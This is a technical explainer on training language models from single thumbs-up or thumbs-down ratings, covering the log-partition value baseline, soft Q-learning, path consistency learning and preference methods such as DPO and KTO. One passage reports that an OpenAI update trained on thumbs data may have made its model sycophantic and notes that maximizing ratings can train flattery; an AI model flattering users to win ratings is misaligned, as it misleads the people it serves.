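# Learning the log-partition function as a value baseline when each prompt has one rated response

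## The training objective for single rated responses and its normalizer

A language model assigns a probability to every text that could follow a prompt. Developers first train it to imitate human writing, then usually train it further on people's judgments of its answers, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Many methods for this stage need comparisons, in which a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Chat services, however, routinely collect one response per prompt, sometimes with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down from the user. Researchers call these records single-trajectory, pointwise or unpaired data; a plainer term is single-response data.

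The exact training target for single-response data contains an unknown number for each prompt, the logarithm of a normalizing constant (called a partition function in physics). Training on comparisons avoids this problem, but one rated response is not enough to determine the number. One remedy is to train a second neural network to predict it from the prompt.

### Ratings instead of pairs

The main argument for using single rated responses is that they cost less to collect than comparisons. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024) write in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* that paid raters generally produce the comparisons, while ordinary users can give thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings at a much larger scale. They add that comparisons get harder as models improve, because raters must choose between two strong answers.

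Few users rate responses, so an abundance of ratings depends on heavy traffic. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) examined Google's Cider Chat, an assistant for software developers, and reports thumbs on only about 200 turns, 0.6% of the total, spread over about 2% of conversations. At the same rate, a service with ten million conversations a day would log ratings in about 200,000 of them.

Developers train on these ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, the company's model update of April 25, 2025 included an extra reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs data. In its early assessment, OpenAI said this change may have helped make the model sycophantic when combined with others that had each looked beneficial alone. The mathematics below does not prevent this, because it maximizes the rating and so trains the model to flatter if the rating favours flattery.

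### The objective and its exact solution

The prompt is x, the response is y, and the rating is r(x,y), which is 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down. A *policy* π is a language model, described by the probability π(y|x) that it answers x with y. The *reference policy* π_ref is the model before this stage of training. The *behaviour policy* μ produced the responses in the log. It may be an older model or a mixture of several, and often nobody has recorded its probabilities.

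Maximizing the rating alone is a poor objective. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that with 0/1 rewards infinitely many policies reach the perfect score, and that one which repeats a single approved answer forever scores exactly as well as one that keeps all the variety of the original model. The usual fix is a penalty for moving away from the reference. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the movement:

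KL(π‖π_ref) = E_π[ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

Here E_π means the average over responses that π itself would write. The quantity inside the average is the *log-ratio*, which records how much more likely the trained policy makes a response than the reference does. The divergence is never negative, and it equals zero only when the two policies agree everywhere. The KL-regularized objective for a prompt is then

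J(π) = E_π[ r(x,y) ] − τ·KL(π‖π_ref)

where τ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. (Many papers write β for τ.)

This objective has an exact solution. Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of a textbook on the field, derives it line by line, and the argument needs only algebra and the fact that KL is never negative. Both terms of J are averages over π, so they merge into one:

J(π) = E_π[ r(x,y) − τ·log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

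Pull out −τ, and write r/τ as the logarithm of exp(r/τ):

J(π) = −τ·E_π[ log( π(y|x) / ( π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/τ) ) ) ]

This looks like a KL divergence between π and the expression in the denominator. It falls short of being one because the denominator, added up over all responses, does not come to 1. It comes to

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/τ)

Dividing by Z(x) gives a proper probability distribution, the *tilted optimum*:

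π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/τ) / Z(x)

With π* in place the objective becomes

J(π) = τ·log Z(x) − τ·KL(π‖π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is largest, at zero, when π = π* and nowhere else. So π* is the unique best policy: the reference, with each response reweighted by the exponential of its rating. The remaining term gets its own name, the *log-partition value*:

V*(x) = τ·log Z(x) = τ·log E_ref[ exp(r(x,y)/τ) ]

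with E_ref the average over responses from the reference. It is the highest score that any policy can reach on the prompt once it has paid the penalty, and this is why "value" is a fair word for it. In Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, the result follows in two lines from a general identity, along with a reminder that the formula is older than its use here: Todorov and Kappen had it in control theory in the 2000s, and Ziebart in reinforcement learning by 2010.

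Now take the logarithm of the formula for π* and rearrange:

r(x,y) − V*(x) = τ·log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Almost everything later depends on this equation. It holds for each response separately, whoever wrote it, so it applies to old logged responses as well as fresh ones. The log contains the rating, and the two models give the log-ratio for any candidate policy, so the only unknown is V*(x). Methods based on pairs eliminate V*(x) by subtracting the equations for two responses to the same prompt. That subtraction is impossible with one response per prompt, so the direct reward optimization (DRO) method of Richemond and colleagues learns V* with a network.

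Dymetman's paper on binary rewards uses an example with five possible responses, to which the reference gives probabilities 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25. The first three have reward 1 and the last two have reward 0. At τ = 1, Z is 0.5·e + 0.5 ≈ 1.86, so V* ≈ 0.62. The optimum multiplies the probability of each approved response by e/1.86 ≈ 1.46 and that of each disapproved one by 1/1.86 ≈ 0.54, giving about 0.146, 0.322, 0.263, 0.134 and 0.134. The equation holds for both ratings, since 1 − 0.62 = 0.38 is the logarithm of 1.46 and 0 − 0.62 = −0.62 is the logarithm of 0.54. The approved responses stay in the same proportions to one another because they have the same rating.

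V* also absorbs any rating bias that depends only on the prompt. If users rate every answer about taxes half a point lower, V* for those prompts falls by half a point and π* does not change.

### Why nobody can add it up

Z(x) is a sum over every text the model could write. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), there are around 10^470 texts of 100 tokens, and computing the sum exactly would require a probability and a rating for each one.

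V* depends on an average over the reference policy, so one can estimate the sum by drawing several responses from the reference, rating them, and averaging exp(r/τ). *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (Brantley, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this for mathematics problems, where a program checks each answer with very little computation. This doesn't work for a log of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because there is no such program to rate the new responses and the user who asked the question has left.

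Estimating V* from the single logged response gives τ·log exp(r/τ), which is just r. Zhang (2026) notes in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* that the left side of the equation is then zero for every record, so a policy that starts at the reference has nothing to learn. The logged responses also come from μ, so averaging exp(r/τ) over them estimates the normalizer for μ instead of the one for π_ref, unless the average is corrected for the difference. Any usable estimate has to use information from other prompts.

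### How the value differs from the mean reward

It is tempting to treat V*(x) as the prompt's average rating, which is a familiar thing to predict. The two can be far apart. Averaging the equation above over responses from the reference gives the exact gap, which Zhang also derives:

V*(x) = E_ref[ r(x,y) ] + τ·KL(π_ref‖π*)

The KL term is positive whenever the reference's responses differ in rating, so V* exceeds their mean rating. Averaging over π* instead shows that V* equals the mean rating under π* minus the penalty for diverging from the reference. V* therefore lies between the average rating before training and the average rating after ideal training.

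For 0/1 ratings the sum collapses. If the reference earns a thumbs-up with probability p on a prompt, then exp(r/τ) equals e^(1/τ) with probability p and 1 otherwise, and

V* = τ·log( 1 − p + p·e^(1/τ) )

| p (mean reward) | τ | V* | Success rate of the tilted optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.93 | above 0.999 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
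| 0.05 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.999 |

In the bottom row, users approve only 5% of the reference policy's responses, yet the value is 0.70. If the mean, 0.05, were used instead, every approved response would have to become e^9.5 times likelier, a factor of about 13,000. No policy can satisfy this, because those responses already hold 5% of the probability and their total would rise to more than 600. With 0.70, the required factor is about 20, which takes the approved responses from 5% to nearly 100%.

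Both ends of the range are simple. For large τ, Zhang gives the approximation

V* ≈ mean + variance/(2τ)

where the variance is that of the rating under the reference. As τ grows, the second term dies away and the mean remains. The approximation is already decent at p = 0.5 and τ = 1, where it gives 0.625 against the exact 0.620. At p = 0.05 and τ = 0.1 it gives 0.29 against 0.70, and is useless.

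As τ shrinks toward zero, V* climbs to the best rating among the responses that the reference can produce at all. For thumbs this means 1 on any prompt where p is above zero, and the approach to the limit has a readable form:

V* ≈ 1 − τ·log(1/p)

The 1 is the reward for always succeeding, and the rest is the KL penalty for moving away from the reference. Dymetman shows that the optimal policy tends toward the reference restricted to its successful responses, and that the KL divergence of this restricted policy from the reference is log(1/p). With p = 0.05 and τ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × 3.0 = 0.30, which leaves 0.70.

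The same τ therefore has very different effects on different prompts. Dymetman computes that the optimum succeeds 90% of the time at a τ of about 0.23 if the reference succeeds on 10% of tries, and at about 0.45 if it succeeds on half. If the reference already succeeds 90% of the time, τ must be infinite, which leaves the reference unchanged. In a log of real traffic, p varies from prompt to prompt and V* varies with it, so no single constant can replace V* for both easy and hard prompts.

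User ratings also break the derivation's assumption that r is a fixed function of prompt and response, because two users can rate the same text differently. In Zhang's example, only one action is possible, and a fair coin decides whether the reward is 0 or 1. No policy can change the odds, so the best attainable value is 0.5, yet the binary formula with p = 0.5 gives 0.62 at τ = 1. For user ratings, it makes sense to read r(x,y) as the average rating that the response would get from many users. Plugging the raw thumbs-up rate into the formula then overstates V* whenever users disagree about the same text.

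### What a baseline does in ordinary training

Reinforcement learning methods have long subtracted a prompt-dependent number, called a *baseline*, from the reward. In ordinary policy-gradient training, the current policy writes a response, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to write that response again, in proportion to the reward. If every response to a prompt earns between 0.9 and 1.0, each one gets a strong push upward, and the noise from which responses happened to be sampled obscures the useful signal about which ones were better. Subtracting 0.95 leaves small positive and negative pushes. The usual baseline is the expected reward of the current policy. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a separate critic network to predict it, while group relative policy optimization (GRPO) averages the rewards of several responses to the same prompt. Brantley and colleagues stress the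 contrast with V*, which depends only on the reference, the rewards and τ, and so doesn't change as the policy trains.

An ordinary baseline can be wrong and do no lasting harm. The push on the policy's weights for a response y is the reward times ∇log π(y|x), the direction that makes y more likely. Averaged over the policy's own responses, that direction is

Σ_y π(y|x)·∇log π(y|x) = Σ_y ∇π(y|x) = ∇1 = 0

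because the probabilities always add up to 1. A constant times zero is zero, so any baseline that depends only on the prompt leaves the average update alone. A bad choice costs noise and nothing else.

The cancellation requires that the responses come from the policy being trained, which is called *on-policy* data. Thumbs data are *off-policy* because μ wrote the responses, so the average is over μ instead of π. Take a prompt with two possible responses, A and B, and a policy controlled by one weight. If the policy gives A probability q and A makes up a fraction m of the log, the average direction is m − q. On-policy, m equals q and the average direction is zero. If the log is 90% A and the policy gives A a probability of 50%, the average direction is 0.4, and subtracting a constant b from every rating pushes A down by 0.4·b on average, regardless of how users rated it. Richemond and colleagues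 note that in their own method, too, the subtracted value does more than reduce noise, since removing it or replacing it with another function of the prompt would bias the update.

Weighting each record by π(y|x)/μ(y|x) would restore the cancellation. But this requires knowing μ(y|x), which a log of user ratings may not contain, and the ratio can vary by many orders of magnitude for long responses.

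## Soft Q-learning and path consistency learning, 2017 to 2021

A policy can also learn from another policy's choices without weighting each record by π/μ. In 2017, researchers working on games and simulated robots derived an equation that the best regularized policy satisfies along every sequence of actions, whichever policy chose them. They trained policies by reducing violations of this equation. It includes the value of the sequence's starting state, which is a log-partition function.

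### From a maximum to a log-sum-exp

In these problems an agent moves through a series of states. In state s it takes an action a, receives a reward r(s,a) and arrives in a new state s′. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later. Q-learning, a standard method for such problems, estimates Q(s,a), the total reward from taking a and then acting as well as possible. The value of a state is the maximum over its actions:

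V(s) = max_a Q(s,a), where Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ·V(s′)

The optimal policy here always takes the best action. Entropy regularization adds a bonus of −τ·log π(a|s) at each step, so the agent earns something for keeping its choices varied. The maximum then becomes a log-sum-exp, and the policy a softmax:

V*(s) = τ·log Σ_a exp( Q*(s,a)/τ )

π*(a|s) = exp( (Q*(s,a) − V*(s))/τ )

This is the tilted optimum again, with equal reference probabilities for all actions. Dividing by exp(V*/τ) makes the action probabilities add up to 1, so V*/τ is the policy's log-partition function. *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues, 2017) uses the same term. As τ goes to zero, the log-sum-exp approaches the ordinary maximum.

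Suppose a state has two actions, with Q equal to 1 and 0, and τ = 1. Then V* is log(e + 1) ≈ 1.31, which is higher than the better action's Q of 1 because of the entropy bonus. If a KL penalty toward the uniform policy replaces the bonus, V* drops by log 2 to 0.62, the same log-partition value found earlier for a prompt on which users approve half of the reference's responses.

Haarnoja and colleagues prove that alternating between the equations for Q and V converges to Q* and V*, and they call the practical version soft Q-learning. Their robots have continuous actions, so the sum over actions becomes an integral that they cannot compute. They estimate it by drawing actions from some distribution q, averaging exp(Q/τ)/q(a), and taking the logarithm. A uniform q works poorly when actions have many dimensions, and they recommend using the current policy as q. The formula for π* implies that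 if the policy is exactly the softmax of Q, the ratio exp(Q/τ)/π(a) equals exp(V/τ) for every action, so a single draw gives V without error. But the estimate requires a Q network that returns a number for any action, including actions nobody took, and a log of user ratings doesn't provide one.

### Policy gradients and soft Q-learning

Q-learning fits a value function by regression, while policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, showed that under this kind of regularization the two make the same update on average. They begin with a one-step problem and a KL penalty toward a reference policy, which is the setting of single-response data. They write the predicted reward of an action as v + τ·log(π(a)/π_ref(a)), where v is the normalizer. The regression loss is then

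½·( v + τ·log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) − r )²

When the actions come from the current policy, the gradient of this loss splits into τ times the policy gradient of the KL-regularized objective J(π) and a term that moves v toward J(π). This split relies on the same cancellation that keeps a baseline from biasing the on-policy gradient. When the actions come from another policy, the loss is still well defined, but its gradient is no longer a policy gradient.

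The equivalence also fixes the weight of the value error relative to the policy term at 1/τ. At the usual τ of 0.01 for Atari games, that weight is 100, whereas practitioners normally use about 0.5. Schulman and colleagues found that a weight of 100 made learning unstable for both kinds of method. Once they rescaled the gradients to the usual setting, the learning curves of the two update rules were almost identical in most games. So even when V and π share a squared error, how fast V learns relative to π still has to be tuned.

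Another of their Atari experiments compared an entropy bonus with a KL penalty toward the uniform policy. The two differ only by a constant per step, but this made a big difference to the results, because adding a positive amount at every step rewards the agent for prolonging the game. When an episode has only one step, the agent can't prolong it, and the constant only shifts V.

Richemond and Maginnis (2017), in *A Short Variational Proof of Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q Learning*, gave a shorter proof of the equivalence. Richemond later led the work on DRO. The 2017 proof starts from the identity that gave V* and π* in the previous section, known in probability theory as the Donsker–Varadhan formula, which directly proves the one-step case. They describe their proof for longer episodes as heuristic. They also show that, for bounded rewards, the average reward of a policy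 π falls short of the optimal policy's by at most a constant times the square root of KL(π*‖π).

### Path consistency learning

Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017), in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*, turned the link between policy and value into a training method. Taking the logarithm of the softmax policy gives, for every state and every action,

V*(s) − γ·V*(s′) = r(s,a) − τ·log π*(a|s)

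This is the one-step consistency equation. Applying it again at s′, and again at the state after that, makes the intermediate values cancel. For a path of d actions starting in state s_0,

V*(s_0) − γ^d·V*(s_d) = Σ_i γ^i·[ r(s_i,a_i) − τ·log π*(a_i|s_i) ]

with i running from 0 to d − 1.

In a small example with τ = 1 and γ = 1, the agent can stop in the start state for a reward of 1 or continue for a reward of 0. If it continues, it chooses between a good action with a reward of 1 and a bad action with a reward of 0, and then the episode ends. The second state has value log(e + 1) ≈ 1.313, and the start state has value log(e + e^1.313) ≈ 1.862. The optimal policy stops with probability 0.42. If it continues, it takes the good action with probability 0.73.

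| Path | Total reward | Total of −log π* | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | 0.862 | 1.862 |
| Continue, then good action | 1 | 0.549 + 0.313 | 1.862 |
| Continue, then bad action | 0 | 0.549 + 1.313 | 1.862 |

Every path gives the start state's value, even a path with low reward. The optimal policy assigns low probability to actions that lead to poor outcomes, and the larger −log π* exactly offsets the lower reward.

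The converse also holds, and the method relies on it. If a policy π and a function V satisfy the one-step equation for all states and actions, then π is the optimal policy and V is the optimal value. To prove this for a single decision, suppose v = q_a − τ·log π_a for every action a, where q_a is the action's reward. Then π_a = exp((q_a − v)/τ), and because probabilities add up to 1, v must equal τ·log Σ_a exp(q_a/τ). For longer problems, the proof also uses the fact that, with γ below 1, the log-sum-exp update brings any two value functions closer together, so it can leave only one function unchanged.

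Path consistency learning (PCL) uses one network for the policy and another for the value. For each stretch of d steps it computes the violation

C = −V(s_0) + γ^d·V(s_d) + Σ_i γ^i·[ r(s_i,a_i) − τ·log π(a_i|s_i) ]

and reduces ½·C² by gradient descent on both networks. A positive C means that the path turned out better than the two networks together implied. The update then makes the actions on the path more likely and raises the value of its first state. A negative C does the reverse.

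The equation holds on each path, not just on average over the policy's own paths, so PCL can train on old paths without correcting for which policy produced them. Advantage actor-critic methods (A2C and its asynchronous form A3C) use similar-looking updates, but their value network has to track the current policy's expected reward instead of the fixed V*. Ordinary Q-learning can also reuse old data, but only one step at a time. Over several steps, the rewards after a suboptimal action don't reliably indicate the best achievable value, and Q-learning lacks the log-probability terms that correct for this.

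Nachum and colleagues point out that the squared loss biases training when the environment's transitions are random, because the average of C² over samples is not the square of the average of C. Q-learning has the same problem.

Unified PCL is a version of path consistency learning with a single set of parameters. One network outputs Q(s,a) for each action, the log-sum-exp of these outputs gives V, and their softmax gives π. With one-step paths, this is a form of soft Q-learning. Unified PCL needs no separate value network, but it requires computing the sum of exp(Q/τ) over all actions.

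The experiments used a decision tree of depth 20 with random rewards and a set of small algorithmic tasks, such as copying a string, reversing it, or adding numbers in base three. PCL and A3C performed similarly on the easy tasks, but PCL did clearly better on the tree, on removing duplicate characters, and most of all on addition. Q-learning with experience replay did worse than PCL on every task. Unified PCL did slightly worse than PCL on the simpler tasks and as well or better on the harder ones. Each training batch held 400 episodes, but adding just 10 expert demonstrations to the stored data substantially improved results on the hardest tasks, with no change to the algorithm.

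This is good evidence that the equation can use data from other sources, but weaker evidence that it can learn from a fixed log. PCL kept collecting new episodes from its own policy throughout training and mixed them with the stored ones. An agent that overrates an action will eventually try it and see the reward. A model trained only on logged thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings cannot correct its errors this way.

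### A reference policy in place of entropy

PCL rewards randomness, which is the wrong goal for a language model, since a uniform choice among tokens produces gibberish. Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017), in *Trust-PCL*, added a penalty on relative entropy, the KL divergence from a reference policy. With this penalty alone, the path equation becomes

V*(s_0) − γ^d·V*(s_d) = Σ_i γ^i·[ r(s_i,a_i) − τ·log( π*(a_i|s_i)/π_ref(a_i|s_i) ) ]

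Schulman and colleagues had written down the same equation a few months earlier. It follows easily from the entropy version, because the penalty −τ·log(π/π_ref) is an entropy bonus, −τ·log π, plus the term τ·log π_ref, which can be counted as part of the reward. The full Trust-PCL objective also keeps a separate entropy bonus, but many of the best results came with that bonus set to zero.

The reference in Trust-PCL is a running average of the policy's recent parameters, reaching back about 100 training steps. It limits how fast the policy changes, whereas the fixed reference in language-model training limits how far the policy ends up from where it started. On simulated robots, training became less stable as Nachum and colleagues loosened Trust-PCL's limit, and they concluded that the original PCL, which has no such limit, would fail on these tasks.

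The Trust-PCL paper compared its method with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a leading on-policy method of the time. Within 10 million steps, Trust-PCL reached an average reward of 7,057 on the HalfCheetah robot, against 4,344 for the paper's own TRPO implementation, and 6,104 against 4,348 on the Ant robot. The two methods were close on the simpler Swimmer and Hopper. A TRPO implementation from another source did better than Trust-PCL on Walker2d, and neither method made real progress on Humanoid, the hardest robot tested. When restricted to mostly fresh data, Trust-PCL still achieved good rewards but needed far more experience, so most of its advantage in data efficiency came from reusing old data.

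Two implementation details matter for single-response data. The robots' policy was a simple bell-shaped distribution over actions, which cannot satisfy the equation on every path at once, so Nachum and colleagues replaced the squared loss with the Huber loss, which grows more slowly for large errors. They found this change crucial for stability. They also found that the value network should learn at least as fast as the policy.

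To set the penalty strength automatically, Trust-PCL also estimates the normalizer Z, the average of exp(R/τ) under the reference policy, where R is an episode's total reward. This is the Z(x) of the tilted optimum, with an episode in place of a response. The method averages over the last 100 episodes, assuming for simplicity that they all start in the same state. That assumption does not hold for a log of user conversations, where each prompt is a different starting state and typically occurs once.

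Whether consistency implies optimality depends on the regularizer. In *Path Consistency Learning in Tsallis Entropy Regularized MDPs*, Nachum, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2018) replaced the usual entropy with a variant whose optimal policy gives many actions a probability of exactly zero. They did this because a softmax policy leaves some probability on every bad action, and the resulting loss can grow with the logarithm of the number of actions. The new consistency equation has additional unknowns because the policy formula is truncated at zero, and satisfying it guarantees only a policy within τ/(1 − γ) of the optimum. In experiments, the original entropy did better with few actions and the sparse variant did better with many. On HalfCheetah, discretized into 729 or 15,625 actions, the sparse variant learned faster and reached higher rewards.

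With a KL penalty, the loss relative to the best reward is at most τ·log(1/p), where p is the reference policy's total probability on the best responses. The loss grows with the logarithm of the number of actions only if the reference is uniform. A language model's enormous number of possible responses is therefore only a weak objection to the softmax form when the reference policy is good.

### Reducing the path to a single response

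A rated response is a very short episode. Let the start state be the prompt x and let the only action be the entire response y. The episode then ends, and the final state has value zero. The path equation with a reference policy loses its sum and its discount factors, leaving

V*(x) = r(x,y) − τ·log( π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) )

This is the equation for single rated responses from the previous section, and V*(x) is the value of the start state. The violation C becomes the *residual*, r − V(x) − τ·log-ratio. DRO minimizes the squared residual over logged responses, using a value network for V(x).

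Treating each token as an action gives the same equation for a whole response as treating the response as a single action. The states are then the unfinished responses, the rating arrives after the last token, and γ is 1. Over the whole response, the intermediate values cancel and the token log-ratios add up to the log-ratio of the response. If γ were below 1, the log-ratios would not add up this way, because later tokens would count for less. The token view also gives an equation for every stretch of a response, and later token-level methods for large language models use these additional equations.

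The converse theorem also carries over. If V(x) and π have zero residual for every response that the reference can produce, then π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp((r(x,y) − V(x))/τ). A language model's probabilities add up to 1, so summing over all responses gives V(x) = τ·log Z(x). Fitting the equation across all responses is therefore enough to learn this value without computing Z separately.

This argument fails, however, when each prompt has only one response. For a thumbs-up response at τ = 1, the residual is zero if V is 0.62 and the policy makes the response 1.46 times as likely as the reference does. It is also zero if V is 0 and the factor is 2.72, or if V is 1 and the factor is 1. Each of these pairs is possible as long as the response's new probability stays below 1, because the probabilities of the other responses can adjust to compensate, and the log contains no ratings for them. The PCL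 agents visited the same states repeatedly and tried different actions there, which ruled out wrong pairs of V and π. With single-response data, wrong pairs can be ruled out only through the similarity between prompts, because the networks must treat similar prompts alike.

Random transitions bias the squared loss in PCL because the value of the next state is inside the square, so the network can lower the loss by making its value predictions more similar across states. A single rated response avoids this bias because it has no next state. If users disagree about a response, the expected squared residual equals the squared residual at the average rating plus the variance of the ratings. That variance doesn't depend on V or π, so noisy ratings slow learning but don't change the solution.

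### Path consistency for text generation

*Efficient (Soft) Q-Learning for Text Generation with Limited Good Data* (Guo, Tan and colleagues, 2021) applied PCL to language models. The method builds on Unified PCL and treats each token as an action. A language model outputs a number, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Guo and colleagues interpret the logits as Q-values, so the value of an unfinished text is the log-sum-exp of the logits. This is easy to compute because the sum runs over one vocabulary, not over all possible texts.

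Training combines two squared losses. One applies the consistency equation to a single token, where the reward is zero except at the end. The other applies it from each token to the end of the text, so the final reward directly affects every earlier position. In both, the values come from a slowly updated copy of the network, and the gradient passes only through log π. Since log π depends on all the logits at a position, each update adjusts the logits for the whole vocabulary, whereas ordinary Q-learning adjusts only the logit for the token that occurred. The texts may come from a dataset, another model or the model itself. Guo and colleagues suggest starting with existing texts and adding the model's own samples later.

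They tested the method on tasks without clean examples to imitate:

- For generating a sentence that follows logically from a given one, they used 50,000 training pairs of poor quality. The average probability that the second sentence followed was only 50%, and for more than two fifths of the pairs it was under 20%. The method achieved a better balance of correctness and variety than imitation, imitation of high-reward examples only, and several policy-gradient methods. Removing the loss that runs to the end of the text made it worse.
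- For attacking a classifier, the model had to write sentences that the classifier would accept as following from any premise at all. It discovered that the name "saint-pierre-et-saint-paul" had this effect and built varied sentences around it, while the policy-gradient baseline collapsed to a small set of outputs.
- For steering a small GPT-2 model toward a topic, the method learned short prompts to place before the text. These gave high topic accuracy, and generating a sentence took 0.07 seconds, against 1.05 and 5.58 for two specialized techniques. Training on existing texts alone, without any samples from the model, still beat imitation.

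The last result is the closest to learning from logged data, but even there the rewards came from an automatic scorer that could have rated any text. The experiments therefore do not test learning from one human rating per prompt.

The method also has no explicit reference policy, only an entropy bonus. To keep the output fluent, Guo and colleagues add the log-likelihood under a GPT-2 model to the reward. This term introduces GPT-2 as a reference through the reward, because an entropy bonus plus an equally weighted log-likelihood term is the same as a KL penalty toward the GPT-2 model, the identity behind Trust-PCL.

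Guo and colleagues report that starting from a pretrained model was difficult, and they suspect a mismatch between the objectives of pretraining and soft Q-learning. One possible mismatch is in the overall level of the logits. Adding 5 to every logit at a position leaves the probabilities unchanged, so pretraining by imitation does not determine the level. But the same shift raises the log-sum-exp, which soft Q-learning treats as the value, by 5. A loss whose gradient passes only through log π does not directly correct the level either. A separate value network avoids this problem because the policy can keep its pretrained logits while V learns its own scale from the ratings.

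## How preference methods avoided the normalizer, 2023 to 2024

A value network is one way to handle the unknown V*(x). Comparisons offer another, and most work on human feedback in 2023 and 2024 relied on them. Take two responses to the same prompt, a preferred one y_w and a rejected one y_l, write the optimality equation for each, and subtract:

r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) = τ·Δ

Here Δ is the log-ratio of y_w minus the log-ratio of y_l. V*(x) is the same in both equations, so it cancels.

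### Three losses for pairs

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) turned this cancellation into the most widely used method of the period, DPO. It assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers y_w with probability σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Replacing the reward difference with τ·Δ gives a loss that contains only the two language models:

DPO: −log σ(τ·Δ)

If the same response wins every comparison, this loss keeps falling as Δ grows. Identity preference optimization (IPO), which Azar and colleagues published in 2023, has a finite target instead. In the form that Richemond and colleagues give, its loss is

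IPO: (τ·Δ − 1)²

REBEL, a 2024 method from Gao, Chang and colleagues, uses numerical rewards for both responses and fits their difference. It measures log-ratios against the policy from the previous round of training:

REBEL: ( r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) − τ·Δ )²

A squared loss of this form also follows from the single-response residual. Richemond and colleagues show that if V(x) takes the value that best fits the current policy, the remaining loss is half the variance of r − τ·log-ratio across responses to the prompt. Estimating that variance takes at least two draws, and half the squared difference between two draws is an unbiased estimate, so a second response can replace the value network.

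The subtraction also removes the level of the ratings, which shows how a response compares with all the others the model could have written. Two responses rated 0.9 and 0.8 give the same equation as two rated 0.2 and 0.1. If both get a thumbs-down, the equation requires only that their probabilities change by the same factor. On a prompt where 90% of the reference's responses earn a thumbs-up, the tilted optimum at τ = 1 cuts the probability of each bad response to 39% of its value under the reference, but a pair of bad responses doesn't determine the size of that cut.

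The larger loss is in the data, because a response without a partner gives no equation at all.

### KTO and its reference point

Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) accepts these records without a value network. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, start from prospect theory, which describes how people judge uncertain outcomes. People compare an outcome with a reference point, respond less and less to further gains or losses, and usually feel losses more strongly than gains. KTO applies this pattern to the log-ratio of a response. Its loss is the average over the data of λ_y − v(x,y), where

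v = λ_D·σ( τ·(log-ratio − z0) ) for a thumbs-up

v = λ_U·σ( τ·(z0 − log-ratio) ) for a thumbs-down

The weights λ_D and λ_U set the importance of desirable and undesirable responses, and λ_y is whichever applies. (The KTO paper describes τ as risk aversion.)

The reference point z0 is the current policy's KL divergence from the reference, an average log-ratio over the policy's own responses. Sampling those responses during training is slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues use a cheaper estimate:

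1. Take a mini-batch of m records and shift the responses by one place, so that each prompt gets the response to a different prompt.
2. Compute the log-ratio of each mismatched response and average the m results.
3. Replace a negative average with zero, and use the result as z0 for every record in the mini-batch, without passing gradients through it.

They avoid the matching responses because people often chose those as especially good or bad examples, which makes their log-ratios unusually large. They acknowledge that the estimate is biased, but argue that human reference points are too. *DSTC* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which improves code models using tests the models write themselves, goes further and defines z0 as an average over the whole dataset.

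Richemond and colleagues object that KTO assumes the same partition function for every prompt in a batch. Their objection describes the effect correctly but the mechanism imprecisely, because KTO's z0 is a KL divergence, not an estimate of V*.

### An easy prompt and a hard one

Suppose users approve 90% of the reference model's responses to an easy prompt and 10% of its responses to a hard one. At τ = 1, V* is 0.93 for the easy prompt and 0.16 for the hard one. A method that fits the optimality equation with one baseline for both prompts would use roughly the average, 0.55. The table gives the factor by which each response's probability should change.

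| Prompt and rating | With the prompt's own V* | With a shared baseline of 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, thumbs-up | 1.07 | 1.57 |
| Easy, thumbs-down | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| Hard, thumbs-up | 2.32 | 1.57 |
| Hard, thumbs-down | 0.85 | 0.58 |

A thumbs-up is common on the easy prompt, so it should raise the response's probability only slightly. On the hard prompt it is rare and should raise the probability much more. The shared baseline gives both the same increase, and it lowers the probability of ordinary failures on the hard prompt far too much. No policy can reach these targets, because the probabilities would add up to 1.47 for the easy prompt and 0.68 for the hard one. The error arises because the shared baseline treats the prompt's difficulty as part of the response's quality. Comparing a thumbs-up response with a thumbs-down response to the same prompt would avoid it, since the correct factors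 for the two differ by a ratio of 2.72 on both prompts.

KTO does not fit this equation directly, but it has the same blind spot. Its gradient for a record is

± λ_y·τ·σ(τz)·(1 − σ(τz))·∇log π(y|x), with z = log-ratio − z0

The rating alone determines whether the response becomes more or less likely, and z0 affects only the size of the step. At the start of training, every log-ratio and z0 are zero, so with equal λ both thumbs-down records get the same weight, even though the correct changes in their log-probabilities are −0.93 and −0.16.

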